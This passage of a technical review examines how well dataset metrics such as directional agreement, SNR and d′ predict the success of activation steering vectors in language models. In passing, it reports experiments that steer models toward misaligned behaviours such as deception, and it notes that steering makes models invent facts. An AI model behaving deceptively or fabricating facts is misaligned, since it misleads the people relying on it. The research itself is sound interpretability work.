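Without steering, the model solved 18.2% of 500 test problems. It solved 42.6% when steered with the vector from all 541 moments, and 49.6% with the vector from the 36 stable ones. Five random subsets of 36 moments averaged 42.5%, so the improvement over the full set came from keeping the stable moments rather than from using fewer. A stricter threshold of nine out of ten lowered the score. Weighting each moment by its rate, instead of dropping the unstable ones, gained only 2.2 points.

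But if noise were the main problem, cutting 541 examples to 36 at random should have made the vector much worse, because it makes the noise almost four times as large. On average, it made no difference. The false detections are more likely to be systematic errors that share some unrelated feature and pull the vector in a consistent wrong direction.

This is good evidence that filtering can improve steering when most of the labels are wrong. It comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the threshold on the same 500 problems, so 7 points may be an overestimate. The corruption experiments suggest that the gain from using a judge would be small for a dataset with only 5% or 10% errors, if those errors are random.

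### Recomputing the vector on subsets

A developer can estimate the noise in a vector without knowing which labels are wrong. To do this, the developer recomputes the vector from many random subsets of the pairs and measures the cosine similarity between each result and the vector from the full dataset. The similarities show how much the direction depends on the particular pairs.

Let r be the typical distance of a pair's difference from v, divided by the length of v. For a vector from n independent pairs, the cosine similarity with the true average direction is roughly

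1 / √(1 + r²/n)

If r = 5, this gives 0.89 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 250. Random label errors shorten v, which increases r, so a badly labelled dataset needs more pairs to reach the same stability.

Braun ran this check on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. The reference vector for each dataset came from 500 pairs. The subsets had 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 random draws at each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most of them. These similarities are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector.

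Datasets that steered better generally converged faster. Braun shows this by colouring the convergence curves by steerability, but reports no correlation. The two probably go together because r in the formula is small when the pair differences are similar to one another. Convergence speed is therefore closely related to directional agreement, which Braun does correlate with steerability.

The check can also show why a vector has no effect. In the blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad describes a formality vector that barely changed the output of Mistral 7B at any strength. Vectors from different random subsets, each with 70% of the 69 pairs, had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 with one another. The model seemed to resist steering because the extraction had found mostly noise. A sentiment vector that did steer the same model reached 0.95 with 70% subsets. For Qwen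 2.5 7B, the formality vector's similarity was 0.97 with 90% of the pairs and 0.64 with 70%, partly because larger subsets share more pairs. These values are not directly comparable with Braun's because bamdad used the direction of greatest variation instead of the mean difference.

A vector's direction can change without much change in its effect. Braun found that seven prompt formats gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, yet the vectors performed about equally well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the stability of the effect with "sample sensitivity", the variation in steering gain across training subsets of equal size. It also reports how much of the full gain remains with less data. On Gemma 2 9B, the mean difference kept a relatively large part of its gain with only a few examples. That doesn't make it a strong method, since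 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B it raised the score for expressing a concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for a written prompt.

### Why a stable vector can be wrong

Comparing vectors computed from random subsets of the pairs reveals errors that vary from pair to pair, but not an error that all the pairs share, because every subset contains it. For example, if the impatient answer is always option B, the vector from each subset includes a component for the letter B, and the vectors are similar to one another despite the error.

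A shared cue can even make the vector more stable. The length cue in the previous section was three times as large as the behaviour's contribution and left the vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to the behaviour's direction. If every pair shares that cue, the vector becomes √10 times as long while the noise stays the same. If r was 5 without the cue, the expected stability with 100 pairs rises from 0.89 to 0.99.

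*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) provides an example from a model that generates molecules. For each chemical property, the researchers refitted a probe on 100 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training data with replacement. They did this with the original property values and again after removing the part that known confounds could explain. The median cosine similarity was close to 1 for nearly all properties in both cases, so the check could not distinguish the directions that might reflect a confound from the corrected ones.

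A more informative test splits the data by a suspected cue instead of at random. For each trait, Geng and colleagues computed a separate direction from each pair of fictional characters, with one character from each end of the scale. Directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.60 across character pairs, compared with 0.003 for directions of different traits, so the directions reflected the trait and not just the characters. The same approach works for cues such as length or answer letters. For length, a developer can compute one vector from the pairs in which the positive answer is longer and another from those in which it is shorter, then compare them. The test requires enough pairs of both kinds and cannot detect a cue that nobody thought to split by.

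## Separation and directional agreement as predictors of steerability

Two research groups calculated separation and directional agreement for dozens of datasets, then measured how well the resulting vectors steered. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether a dataset check can predict steerability.

### Directional agreement

Let dᵢ again be the activation difference of pair i and v the steering vector. Directional agreement averages the cosine similarity between the two over all N pairs:

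A = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 if all the differences point in the same direction and is close to 0 if they are scattered. The table gives an example with four pairs per dataset and activations with two entries.

| Dataset | Pair differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1), (4, −1), (5, 0), (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.97, 0.97, 1, 1 | 0.99 |
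| Second | (4, 6), (4, −6), (6, 2), (2, −2) | (4, 0) | 0.55, 0.55, 0.95, 0.71 | 0.69 |

The vector (4, 0) describes every pair in the first dataset well. In the second dataset, two pairs differ more in the second entry than in the first, but their second-entry differences have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

The two vectors are identical, so they steer the model in the same way, and agreement can predict steering only indirectly. Scattered differences may mean that the model represents the behaviour differently from one question to the next, in which case no single vector would work well for all the questions.

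Agreement also has a chance level above 0, because each pair's difference is included in the average it is compared with. If the differences have equal lengths and are all perpendicular, as random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly are, the agreement for N pairs is 1/√N. That is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for 10 pairs, so values from datasets of very different sizes are not comparable. A developer can remove this effect by comparing each pair's difference with the average of the others.

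### Two measures of separation

The discriminability index d′ measures separation along the steering vector. Each activation h gets the score h · v / ‖v‖, its position along the direction of v. The index is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the positive and negative examples, and s₊² and s₋² are the corresponding variances. When the scores come from the examples used to compute v, the gap m₊ − m₋ equals the length of v.

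If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and a d′ of 4 to about 0.998. Braun prefers d′ because it keeps growing as the classes move apart, while AUROC can hardly rise once d′ exceeds 4.

Chance can also inflate d′ if the developer computes it on the training examples, because v partly fits their noise. If the labels were random and the activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, d′ with 250 independent examples per class would still be about √(2 × 4,096 / 250) ≈ 5.7. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the chance level is much lower, but computing d′ on held-out examples is safer.

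Bhattarai and Alhanai use a signal-to-noise ratio instead:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the steering vector, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and the trace Tr sums the variances of all activation entries. The denominator therefore includes spread in every direction, whereas d′ includes only spread along the steering vector.

For example, suppose the class means lie 4 units apart and both classes have a variance of 1 along the line between them. Then d′ is 4, regardless of the variance in other directions. If each class also has a variance of 1 in one other direction, the SNR is 16 / (2 + 2) = 4. If each class instead has a variance of 1 in each of 99 other directions, the SNR is 16 / (100 + 100) = 0.08.

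The SNR also doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. If a dataset covers many topics, the activations in each class spread out and the SNR falls. Directional agreement may not change, because both sides of a pair share the same topic, which largely cancels in the difference. So a low SNR can come from either varied questions or a weak signal.

### Thirty-six datasets on one model

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares directional agreement with steering results for 36 multiple-choice datasets from Model-Written Evaluations. Braun and co-authors steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions from the same dataset.

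Agreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the average steerability of the test questions, and of −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable examples. With only 36 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.57 to 0.87. The relation is also visible when the datasets are grouped by steerability, from the best six to the worst six:

| Steerability rank | 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–24 | 25–30 | 31–36 |
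|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Even the best group is far from perfect agreement. At an agreement of 0.48, the part of a typical pair difference perpendicular to the vector is about 1.8 times as long as the part along it. At 0.19, it is about 5 times as long. A dataset of this kind with an agreement of 0.5 is therefore one of the better ones, although the number looks low.

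Separation along the vector, measured by d′, also predicted steering. Braun reports statistically significant correlations between d′ and the steerability rank, the average effect and the share of anti-steerable examples. The positive and negative scores formed two tight clusters with no overlap in the most steerable datasets, but mostly overlapped in the least steerable ones. Agreement and d′ had a correlation of 0.71, so computing both gives less information than two independent checks would.

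One exception is myopic reward, which ranks only 32nd for steerability even though its scores appear to form clusters about as tight as those of the most steerable dataset. The model's activations at layer 13 clearly separate the patient answer from the impatient one, but adding the vector does not reliably produce the impatient answer.

Braun also measured separation along two other directions, which were found using the labels. One came from logistic regression and the other from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which maximizes the gap between classes relative to the spread within them. Along these directions, the classes overlapped little or not at all, even in datasets that steer badly. This is unsurprising, since some plane will almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even with random labels.

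Braun concludes that separability predicts steering along all three directions, but the evidence for LDA is mixed. The d′ values along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with those along the steering vector, and they barely changed across much of the steerability ranking. A developer who wants to predict steering should therefore measure separation along the steering vector rather than the LDA direction.

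### Higher agreement without stronger steering

A correlation across datasets does not mean that raising a dataset's agreement will improve its vector. The seven prompt formats in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* partly test whether it does, because they change the agreement while keeping the behaviour and questions the same.

The formats use different combinations of three elements: an answer letter at the end of the text, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. The standard format uses only the answer letter. In the formats without a letter, the two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the instruction or examples before it.

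Braun found that instructions and examples increased the agreement between pair differences. In the formats with an instruction and no answer letter, the vectors were nearly the same for almost any choice of pairs. If higher agreement caused better steering, these vectors should have worked better than the standard ones. They did not, as the averages over all 36 datasets show:

| Training format | Average change in logit difference | Anti-steerable examples |
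|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (standard) | 1.30 | 33.2% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% |
| Five examples | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Instruction and five examples | 0.99 | 29.9% |
| Answer letter and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% |
| Answer letter and five examples | 0.63 | 42.9% |
| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% |

A second chart in the same paper has somewhat different averages, but the standard format has the largest effect in both charts. The formats with an instruction and no letter have slightly fewer anti-steerable examples.

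This is probably because every positive text in these formats starts with the same instruction and every negative text starts with the opposite one. Every pair difference then includes the difference between the two instructions, which raises directional agreement whether or not it corresponds to the behaviour, just as a shared length cue would.

The comparison may have favoured the vectors trained on the standard format, because all the test questions used it. Still, the large gain in agreement did not come with stronger steering.

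The vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the correlation between their effects across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. A dataset that steered poorly in one format usually steered poorly in the others. On individual questions, the correlations were much lower and sometimes negative. Directional agreement is therefore more useful for comparing datasets in the same format than for choosing a format.

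### Thirty-eight datasets on six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison in September 2026 to two models each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets consist of:

- 26 persona datasets from Model-Written Evaluations
- 5 datasets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics
- 7 categories of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, in which they paired the correct option with an incorrect one

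They computed the vector and the metrics on half of each dataset, then measured steerability on the other half as the slope of the average logit difference. They repeated this at different layers and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one data point.

Besides the SNR and directional agreement, which they call mean μ alignment, they tested two more complex measures. Manifold capacity equals 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a plane can, with high probability, separate random projections of the two classes' point clouds. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the pair differences occupy, using the distances from each difference to its two nearest neighbours.

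The first column of results shows the lowest and highest correlations among the six models. The other two columns combine all the models and control for the dataset or the layer. Each cell gives Pearson's r and then Spearman's ρ.

| Metric | Six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 / 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 / 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
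| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 / 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 / −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.07 / −0.05 |

With all six models pooled and no controls, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for 58% of the variance. Bhattarai and Alhanai call it the best predictor throughout. The SNR had a higher Pearson correlation than directional agreement in five of the six models, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The differences are small, so neither measure has a clear advantage. Manifold capacity takes much more work to compute and predicted steerability less well than either. Intrinsic dimension was nearly useless as a predictor, and the sign of its correlation changed between dataset types.

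To control for the dataset, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each dataset's average from its values and correlated what was left. This compares layers within the same dataset. Controlling for the layer compares datasets at the same layer, which is what a developer needs when choosing between datasets. The SNR did well on that comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For layers within a dataset, the correlation was only 0.56, and 0.43 for the largest model, Qwen 3 14B.

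The relation also held within each type of dataset, so the overall correlation is not just due to some types being easier to steer than others. The SNR's Pearson correlations were 0.58 to 0.81 for the persona datasets, 0.69 to 0.86 for true and false statements, and 0.77 to 0.90 for safety questions. But the last two groups have only five or seven datasets each, so much of the variation within them may come from differences between layers rather than between datasets.

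### A simulation with a known direction

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour, so Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they did. Each activation is a weighted sum of features:

x = αv₀ + Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ

The direction v₀ represents the behaviour, and its weight α is larger on average in positive examples than in negative ones. The other directions vᵢ are background features. Between 20 and 120 of them are active in each activation, with random weights that do not depend on the label. Bhattarai and Alhanai varied the number of dimensions, the number of features, their overlap and the average gap in α. They ran 6,000 simulations of 400 pairs each.

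They then computed the steering vector as usual and measured how well it recovered v₀:

π = (μ · v₀) / ‖μ‖

π is the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one. Its Spearman correlation was 0.91 with the SNR and 0.90 with directional agreement. Both measures were only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. Within simulations that shared the same structure, the median correlation between the SNR and π was 0.92. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this to support the idea that separation predicts steering because it indicates whether the vector has found the true direction.

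A short calculation explains the result. If the background features are independent in the two classes, only random noise can move the vector away from v₀, so the earlier formula for the stability of a vector from n pairs applies. In terms of the SNR, it becomes approximately

π ≈ √(1 − 1/(n × SNR))

With 400 pairs, recovery is 0.71 at an SNR of 0.005 and 0.94 at an SNR of 0.02. The simulation's design therefore produces a strong correlation between SNR and recovery.

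Real datasets can also contain errors that all pairs share, which the simulation leaves out. A cue like the length difference in the earlier example would raise the SNR while turning the vector away from v₀, however many pairs the dataset had. The simulation therefore supports using the SNR to test for noise, but not to test whether the direction represents the intended behaviour.

### The length of the vector

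Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vectors. Suppose two vectors each change the logit difference by 0.5 per unit of length. If one is 2 units long and the other 4, their slopes are 1 and 2. If the activations have the same spread in both datasets, the longer vector also has four times the SNR. The SNR would then predict the slope perfectly, although the developer could get the same effect from the shorter vector by doubling λ.

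An appendix to Bhattarai and Alhanai correlates the two parts of the SNR with steerability separately, for the persona datasets only:

| Model | Squared length alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
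| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, the vector's length alone predicted steerability nearly as well as the SNR, and for Qwen 3 4B it did at least as well. In the Llama models, length had almost no linear correlation with steerability but a moderate rank correlation. Length therefore probably accounts for only part of the result. These figures are hard to interpret more precisely because the data points come from many layers. The typical size of activations changes from layer to layer, so a vector of a given length may have a strong effect at one layer and a weak one at another.

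Directional agreement seems to avoid the problem, since the formula divides by the lengths, and it predicts steerability almost as well as the SNR. But agreement and length are connected. Taking the dot product of v with itself and dividing by ‖v‖ gives

‖v‖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ cos(dᵢ, v)

If all pair differences have the same length L, the vector's length is L times the agreement. In the worked example, more of each difference cancels in the second dataset, so its pair differences must be longer than those in the first (5.9 units on average instead of 4.1) to produce a vector of the same length.

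Braun observed this cancellation in the real datasets. Pair differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets, but vector lengths varied. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If pair differences had equal lengths, raising the agreement from 0.19 to 0.48 would make the vector 2.5 times as long, and so the push 2.5 times as strong at the same λ, even if the direction were no better.

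Vector length cannot easily explain the correlation of −0.78 between directional agreement and the share of anti-steerable examples. As long as the logits respond roughly linearly, making a vector longer multiplies every change in them by the same positive number. A change in the wrong direction gets larger but stays in the wrong direction, so the share of anti-steerable examples does not change. This correlation is therefore the strongest evidence that agreement is related to how well the direction suits the questions.

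A direct test would repeat the steering with vectors of equal length, which Bhattarai and Alhanai did not do. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) equalises lengths by computing, for each layer, the average length m of the vectors for all behaviours, then replacing each vector v with (m/‖v‖)v. Steering at the same λ then adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour at that layer, so differences in their effects come from their directions. If the SNR still predicted the slope after this step, length could not be the reason.

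### How many independent tests there are

Bhattarai and Alhanai's results look more precise than they are because their data points are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all the points from one dataset share the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so 38 datasets would provide 1,216 points if every layer counted. For this model, the reported 95% confidence interval for the SNR's correlation of 0.69 is 0.65 to 0.74, about what 1,216 independent points would give. With 38 independent points, it would be about 0.48 to 0.83.

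Even 38 may overstate the number of independent datasets. Three of the persona datasets concern persuading people to be more helpful, more honest or less harmful, and the seven safety datasets come from one benchmark. Testing six models also provides less than six times the evidence, because datasets that steer well in one model tend to steer well in others, as Tan and colleagues found. The agreement between the models' results does show that the relation is not specific to Llama 2, which addresses the main limitation of Braun's experiments.

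Pooling can also create a misleading correlation or hide a real one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example with function vectors, which make a model carry out a particular task. It measures how similar the vectors from two prompt templates are, and how well a vector from one template works on the other. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in accuracy, and the similarity between the vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. This does not contradict the findings on directional agreement, because the cosine similarity here compares whole vectors, not individual pairs. In a comparable test, the SNR and directional agreement still predicted steerability after controls for the dataset.

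A harder problem is that the vector, the metric and the test questions all come from the same dataset. A high SNR could mean the vector is good, but it could also mean the model's answers to those questions are easy to shift with almost any reasonable vector. The correlation would look the same in either case.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) separates these two possibilities for the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning. It applies vectors computed in one setting to another. The size of the effect depended almost entirely on where the vector was applied. The effect correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with how well the test setting's own vector worked there, but only at 0.11 to 0.22 with how well the transferred vector had worked in its original setting.

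If other behaviours follow the same pattern, a dataset's SNR may mainly reflect its particular questions. It would then poorly predict how the vector performs on other questions, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this, which would require computing the metric on one dataset and steering on another about the same behaviour.

A small steering test may be a better predictor than any of these metrics. Raj chose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four models, using 68 to 300 validation questions per behaviour. The steering effects on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the effects on new test questions. This figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because it covers several models and strengths and both steering directions. Raj's validation and test questions also came from the same datasets, so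 the steering test shares the weakness just described. But it measures steering directly, at the strength the developer plans to use, and it would detect a vector like the one for myopic reward, which steers poorly even though its activations look well separated.

Both studies of separation also measured only the logits of two answer options. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that vectors with better separation could still make free text less fluent. A test on 50 behaviours, described in the next section, found no relation between such metrics and steering in generated text.

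## When the outcome is generated text

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relation between separation and steering success in written responses.

### Fifty behaviours on one model

They chose 50 behaviours of five kinds: personas such as a vegan or a pirate, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style rules such as writing in capitals, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they combined 20 questions with five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage opposite or neutral behaviour, making 200 examples. They took the mean difference at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as the steering vector and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

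Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a Pearson correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score (p = 0.756) and a Spearman correlation of −0.122 (p = 0.397). The 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is roughly −0.32 to 0.24. The main correlations in Braun and in Bhattarai and Alhanai, which were measured with multiple-choice questions, were around 0.7 to 0.8, so sampling noise alone does not explain the gap.

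It is less clear what Bas and Novak correlated. They first define separation as the average activation difference between positive and negative examples. But when they list their statistical tests, they describe it as the difference in trait expression between the two sides of the training data, which would be a difference between two judge scores. If so, they tested how clearly the training texts showed the trait, not how far apart the activations were.

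The slope of the fitted line, −0.055, suggests that the predictor may have been judge scores. A correlation equals the slope times the spread of the predictor divided by the spread of the outcome, so the predictor must have varied about 0.8 times as much as the trait scores (0.045/0.055). Such similar spreads would be natural if both were on the judge's scale from 0 to 100, but an activation difference has its own units and would match only by coincidence. The result is therefore weaker evidence against activation metrics than it first appears.

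### What strong steering does to text

In the same experiments, trait scores rose with steering strength up to a low or moderate level, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths. Over all trials, steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 when a prompt told the model which role to play.

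Multiple-choice tests cannot show this damage, because the model writes no text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) examined it by steering 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Each vector came from 100 contrastive pairs. They used automatic measures to score the summaries for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

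Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability in all three datasets and at all model sizes. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27.

Above strength 2, quality fell substantially in every model, although larger models tolerated stronger steering. Braun and colleagues observed that the models first invented facts that fitted the target, especially when steered for sentiment, and at higher strengths repeated words associated with it. A fluency check would catch the repetition but could miss the invented facts, which a reader can find only by comparing the summary with the article.

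Toxicity hardly changed at steering strengths below 2, and the text had already deteriorated by strength 2. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason toxicity changed so little. If so, better training pairs would not have helped. A model's activations may separate toxic from harmless text very well even if the model does not generate toxic text when steered, so a high separation metric could lead readers to wrongly expect steering to work.

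Prompting alone had almost no effect on quality, and combining it with steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by 0.5 took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but 0.5 was enough when combined with a prompt for the same shift.

### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on the same model. These are the average trait scores for four of the five kinds of behaviour:

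| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They argue that a vector can change a model's general disposition, such as making it sound anxious, but cannot supply the facts about Marie Curie's life and work that the model needs to imitate her. However, the ranking is uncertain. In their description of the strength experiment, personas and style rules reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak lower and decline sooner. Public figures do worst in both accounts, so that finding is the most secure.

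Some high scores may also reflect incoherent text. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting. But Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination, and they discard steering strengths that produce too many non-fluent responses. Bas and Novak scored coherence separately but describe no such filter.

A much larger experiment avoids this problem by counting a response as successful only if it shows the target concept and still answers the prompt coherently. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and many steering strengths, which produced 1.4 million responses. A judge model sorted these into successes, responses without the concept, and responses that no longer answered the prompt. Its labels agreed well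 with human ones (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Steering with mean-difference vectors succeeded in only 16% to 22% of responses, depending on the model. The success rate was 9% to 12% for surface features such as emojis or capitals, 21% to 30% for features such as a formal tone or an explicit warning, and 20% to 27% for personas and topics. The personas in this test were mostly roles such as teacher or lawyer, which a model can play through its writing style. Their relatively high success rate is therefore compatible with the idea that steering fails when the behaviour requires specific facts.

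### More examples and shorter vectors

Bas and Novak also varied the number of training examples. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the strength increased, and the text didn't break down until higher strengths. Their example is the vegan persona. The raw activation difference shrank as the dataset grew, even though steering improved.

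Noise in the average can explain both observations. If r is again the typical distance of a pair's difference from the true average v, relative to the length of v, a vector computed from n independent pairs has a length of roughly

‖v‖ √(1 + r²/n)

because the leftover noise adds length in random directions. If r = 5, the computed vector is 1.87 times as long as v with 10 pairs and 1.12 times as long with 100. The small dataset's vector is therefore about 1.7 times as long as the large one's, but the extra length is all noise. At the same strength it disturbs the text more without pushing any harder towards the behaviour. A developer who chose between these datasets by the length of the vector would pick the worse one.

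### Possible reasons for the missing correlation

If Bas and Novak did use an activation difference, they did not divide it by the spread of the activations. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's multiple-choice results for the same model, vector length alone had almost no linear correlation with steerability but a moderate rank correlation. The lack of normalisation could therefore explain why Bas and Novak found no linear correlation, but it explains less well why they found no rank correlation.

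The outcomes also differ, since steerability measures a change but Bas and Novak used the trait score itself. Suppose steering raises the score for agreeableness from 80 to 85 and the score for deception from 5 to 50. Agreeableness has the higher final score, although steering changed it far less. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every pair of prompt and concept whose unsteered response already counts as a success.

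Averaging over strengths could even reverse a real relation. Suppose a trait score rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the push (strength times vector length) grows to 10 units, then falls steadily to 0 at 20 units. A vector of length 1, averaged over strengths 1 to 20, scores 50. A vector of length 2 with an equally good direction reaches the same peak at strength 5, but from strength 10 onwards it produces useless text that scores 0, so it averages 25. The low average coherence suggests that the experiments included many strengths that were too high, though Bas and Novak do not state exactly how they combined strengths for the correlation.

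Behaviours that require knowledge could hide a relation between separation and steering success among the other behaviours. Texts written as Marie Curie probably differ a lot from neutral texts, so the separation would be large even though steering failed. A few points like this would weaken the overall correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of behaviour would show this effect, but with about ten behaviours of each kind, the estimates would be imprecise. Bas and Novak report only the overall correlation.

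Where the researcher records the activations also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from different parts of the same texts, across four behaviours and three models. The average success rate was 0.476 using activations from the last token of the prompt, but 0.198 using those averaged over the answer alone, even though the answers visibly showed the behaviour. In a multiple-choice pair, the answer letter is close to where the model makes its choice, but in free text, separation at one position may not predict much about how the vector affects hundreds of later tokens. Raj likewise found that vectors tuned on multiple-choice questions transferred unevenly to free-form responses.

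The uncertain predictor and the averaging over strengths are the most serious of these problems, because either could hide a relation even if a properly normalised metric predicted steering well. If the explanation based on knowledge is correct, however, separation metrics fail for a whole class of behaviours, and better statistics would not fix them.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring both outcomes with the same vectors. For about 50 behaviours on one model, they would compute d′ and directional agreement on held-out free-text pairs and scale all vectors to the same length. They would use validation prompts to choose a steering strength for each behaviour, rejecting strengths that made the text incoherent. They would then measure how much steering raised the judged trait score over the unsteered model on new prompts, and the slope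 of the logit difference on multiple-choice questions about the same behaviours.

If d′ predicted the slope but not the judged gain, the problem would lie in generated text itself. If it predicted both, the problem would lie in how Bas and Novak measured separation or success. If it predicted neither, the earlier correlations would depend on the vectors having been built from answer letters. Fifty behaviours would be enough for a useful answer, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. An easier first step would be to reanalyse the existing responses, using d′ as the predictor and the score at the best coherent strength instead of the average score.

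Hundia and colleagues come closest to this design. They measured separation with d′, had GPT-4o-mini judge free-text responses, filtered out non-fluent text and chose the steering strength on validation prompts. Within a behaviour, selecting a layer by d′ usually gave one where steering worked well, so separation can help predict how well steering works in generated text. But this result compares layers, so it does not show whether d′ can predict which of two behaviours will be easier to steer.

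Their results cover only five behaviours, so they are only weak evidence on that question. Three behaviours had high d′ in the multiple-choice data (about 5 to 10) and two had low d′ (1.7 to 2.5). When the vectors came from activations averaged over whole responses, the best judged scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.96 for the high-d′ behaviours and 0.79 for the low-d′ ones. The gains over the unsteered model were closer, at 0.58 and 0.48. The comparison is also limited because the d′ values and these vectors come from different datasets.

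Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the same geometry could be used to identify which individual outputs showed the behaviour. They ran each finished output through the model again without steering and recorded whether its activation lay nearer the positive or the negative average along the steering vector. For multiple-choice answers, they compared this with the model's actual choice using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high d′ and −0.07 to 0.30 for the other two. In generated text, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, so a good result on multiple-choice answers did not guarantee one on generated text.

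### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues predict the outcome for each prompt after steering has begun. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the same tokens through the unsteered model. Because the text is identical, any difference in activations comes from the steering vector. They measure the size and direction of this difference at several layers and token positions, including how closely its direction matches that of the steering vector. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts whether the full response will lack the concept, succeed or become incoherent.

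The classifier's score is its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three outcomes and averages the results. The best possible score is 1. For mean-difference vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts in its training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on concepts that were not. It identified incoherent responses most reliably, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as responses that lacked the concept.

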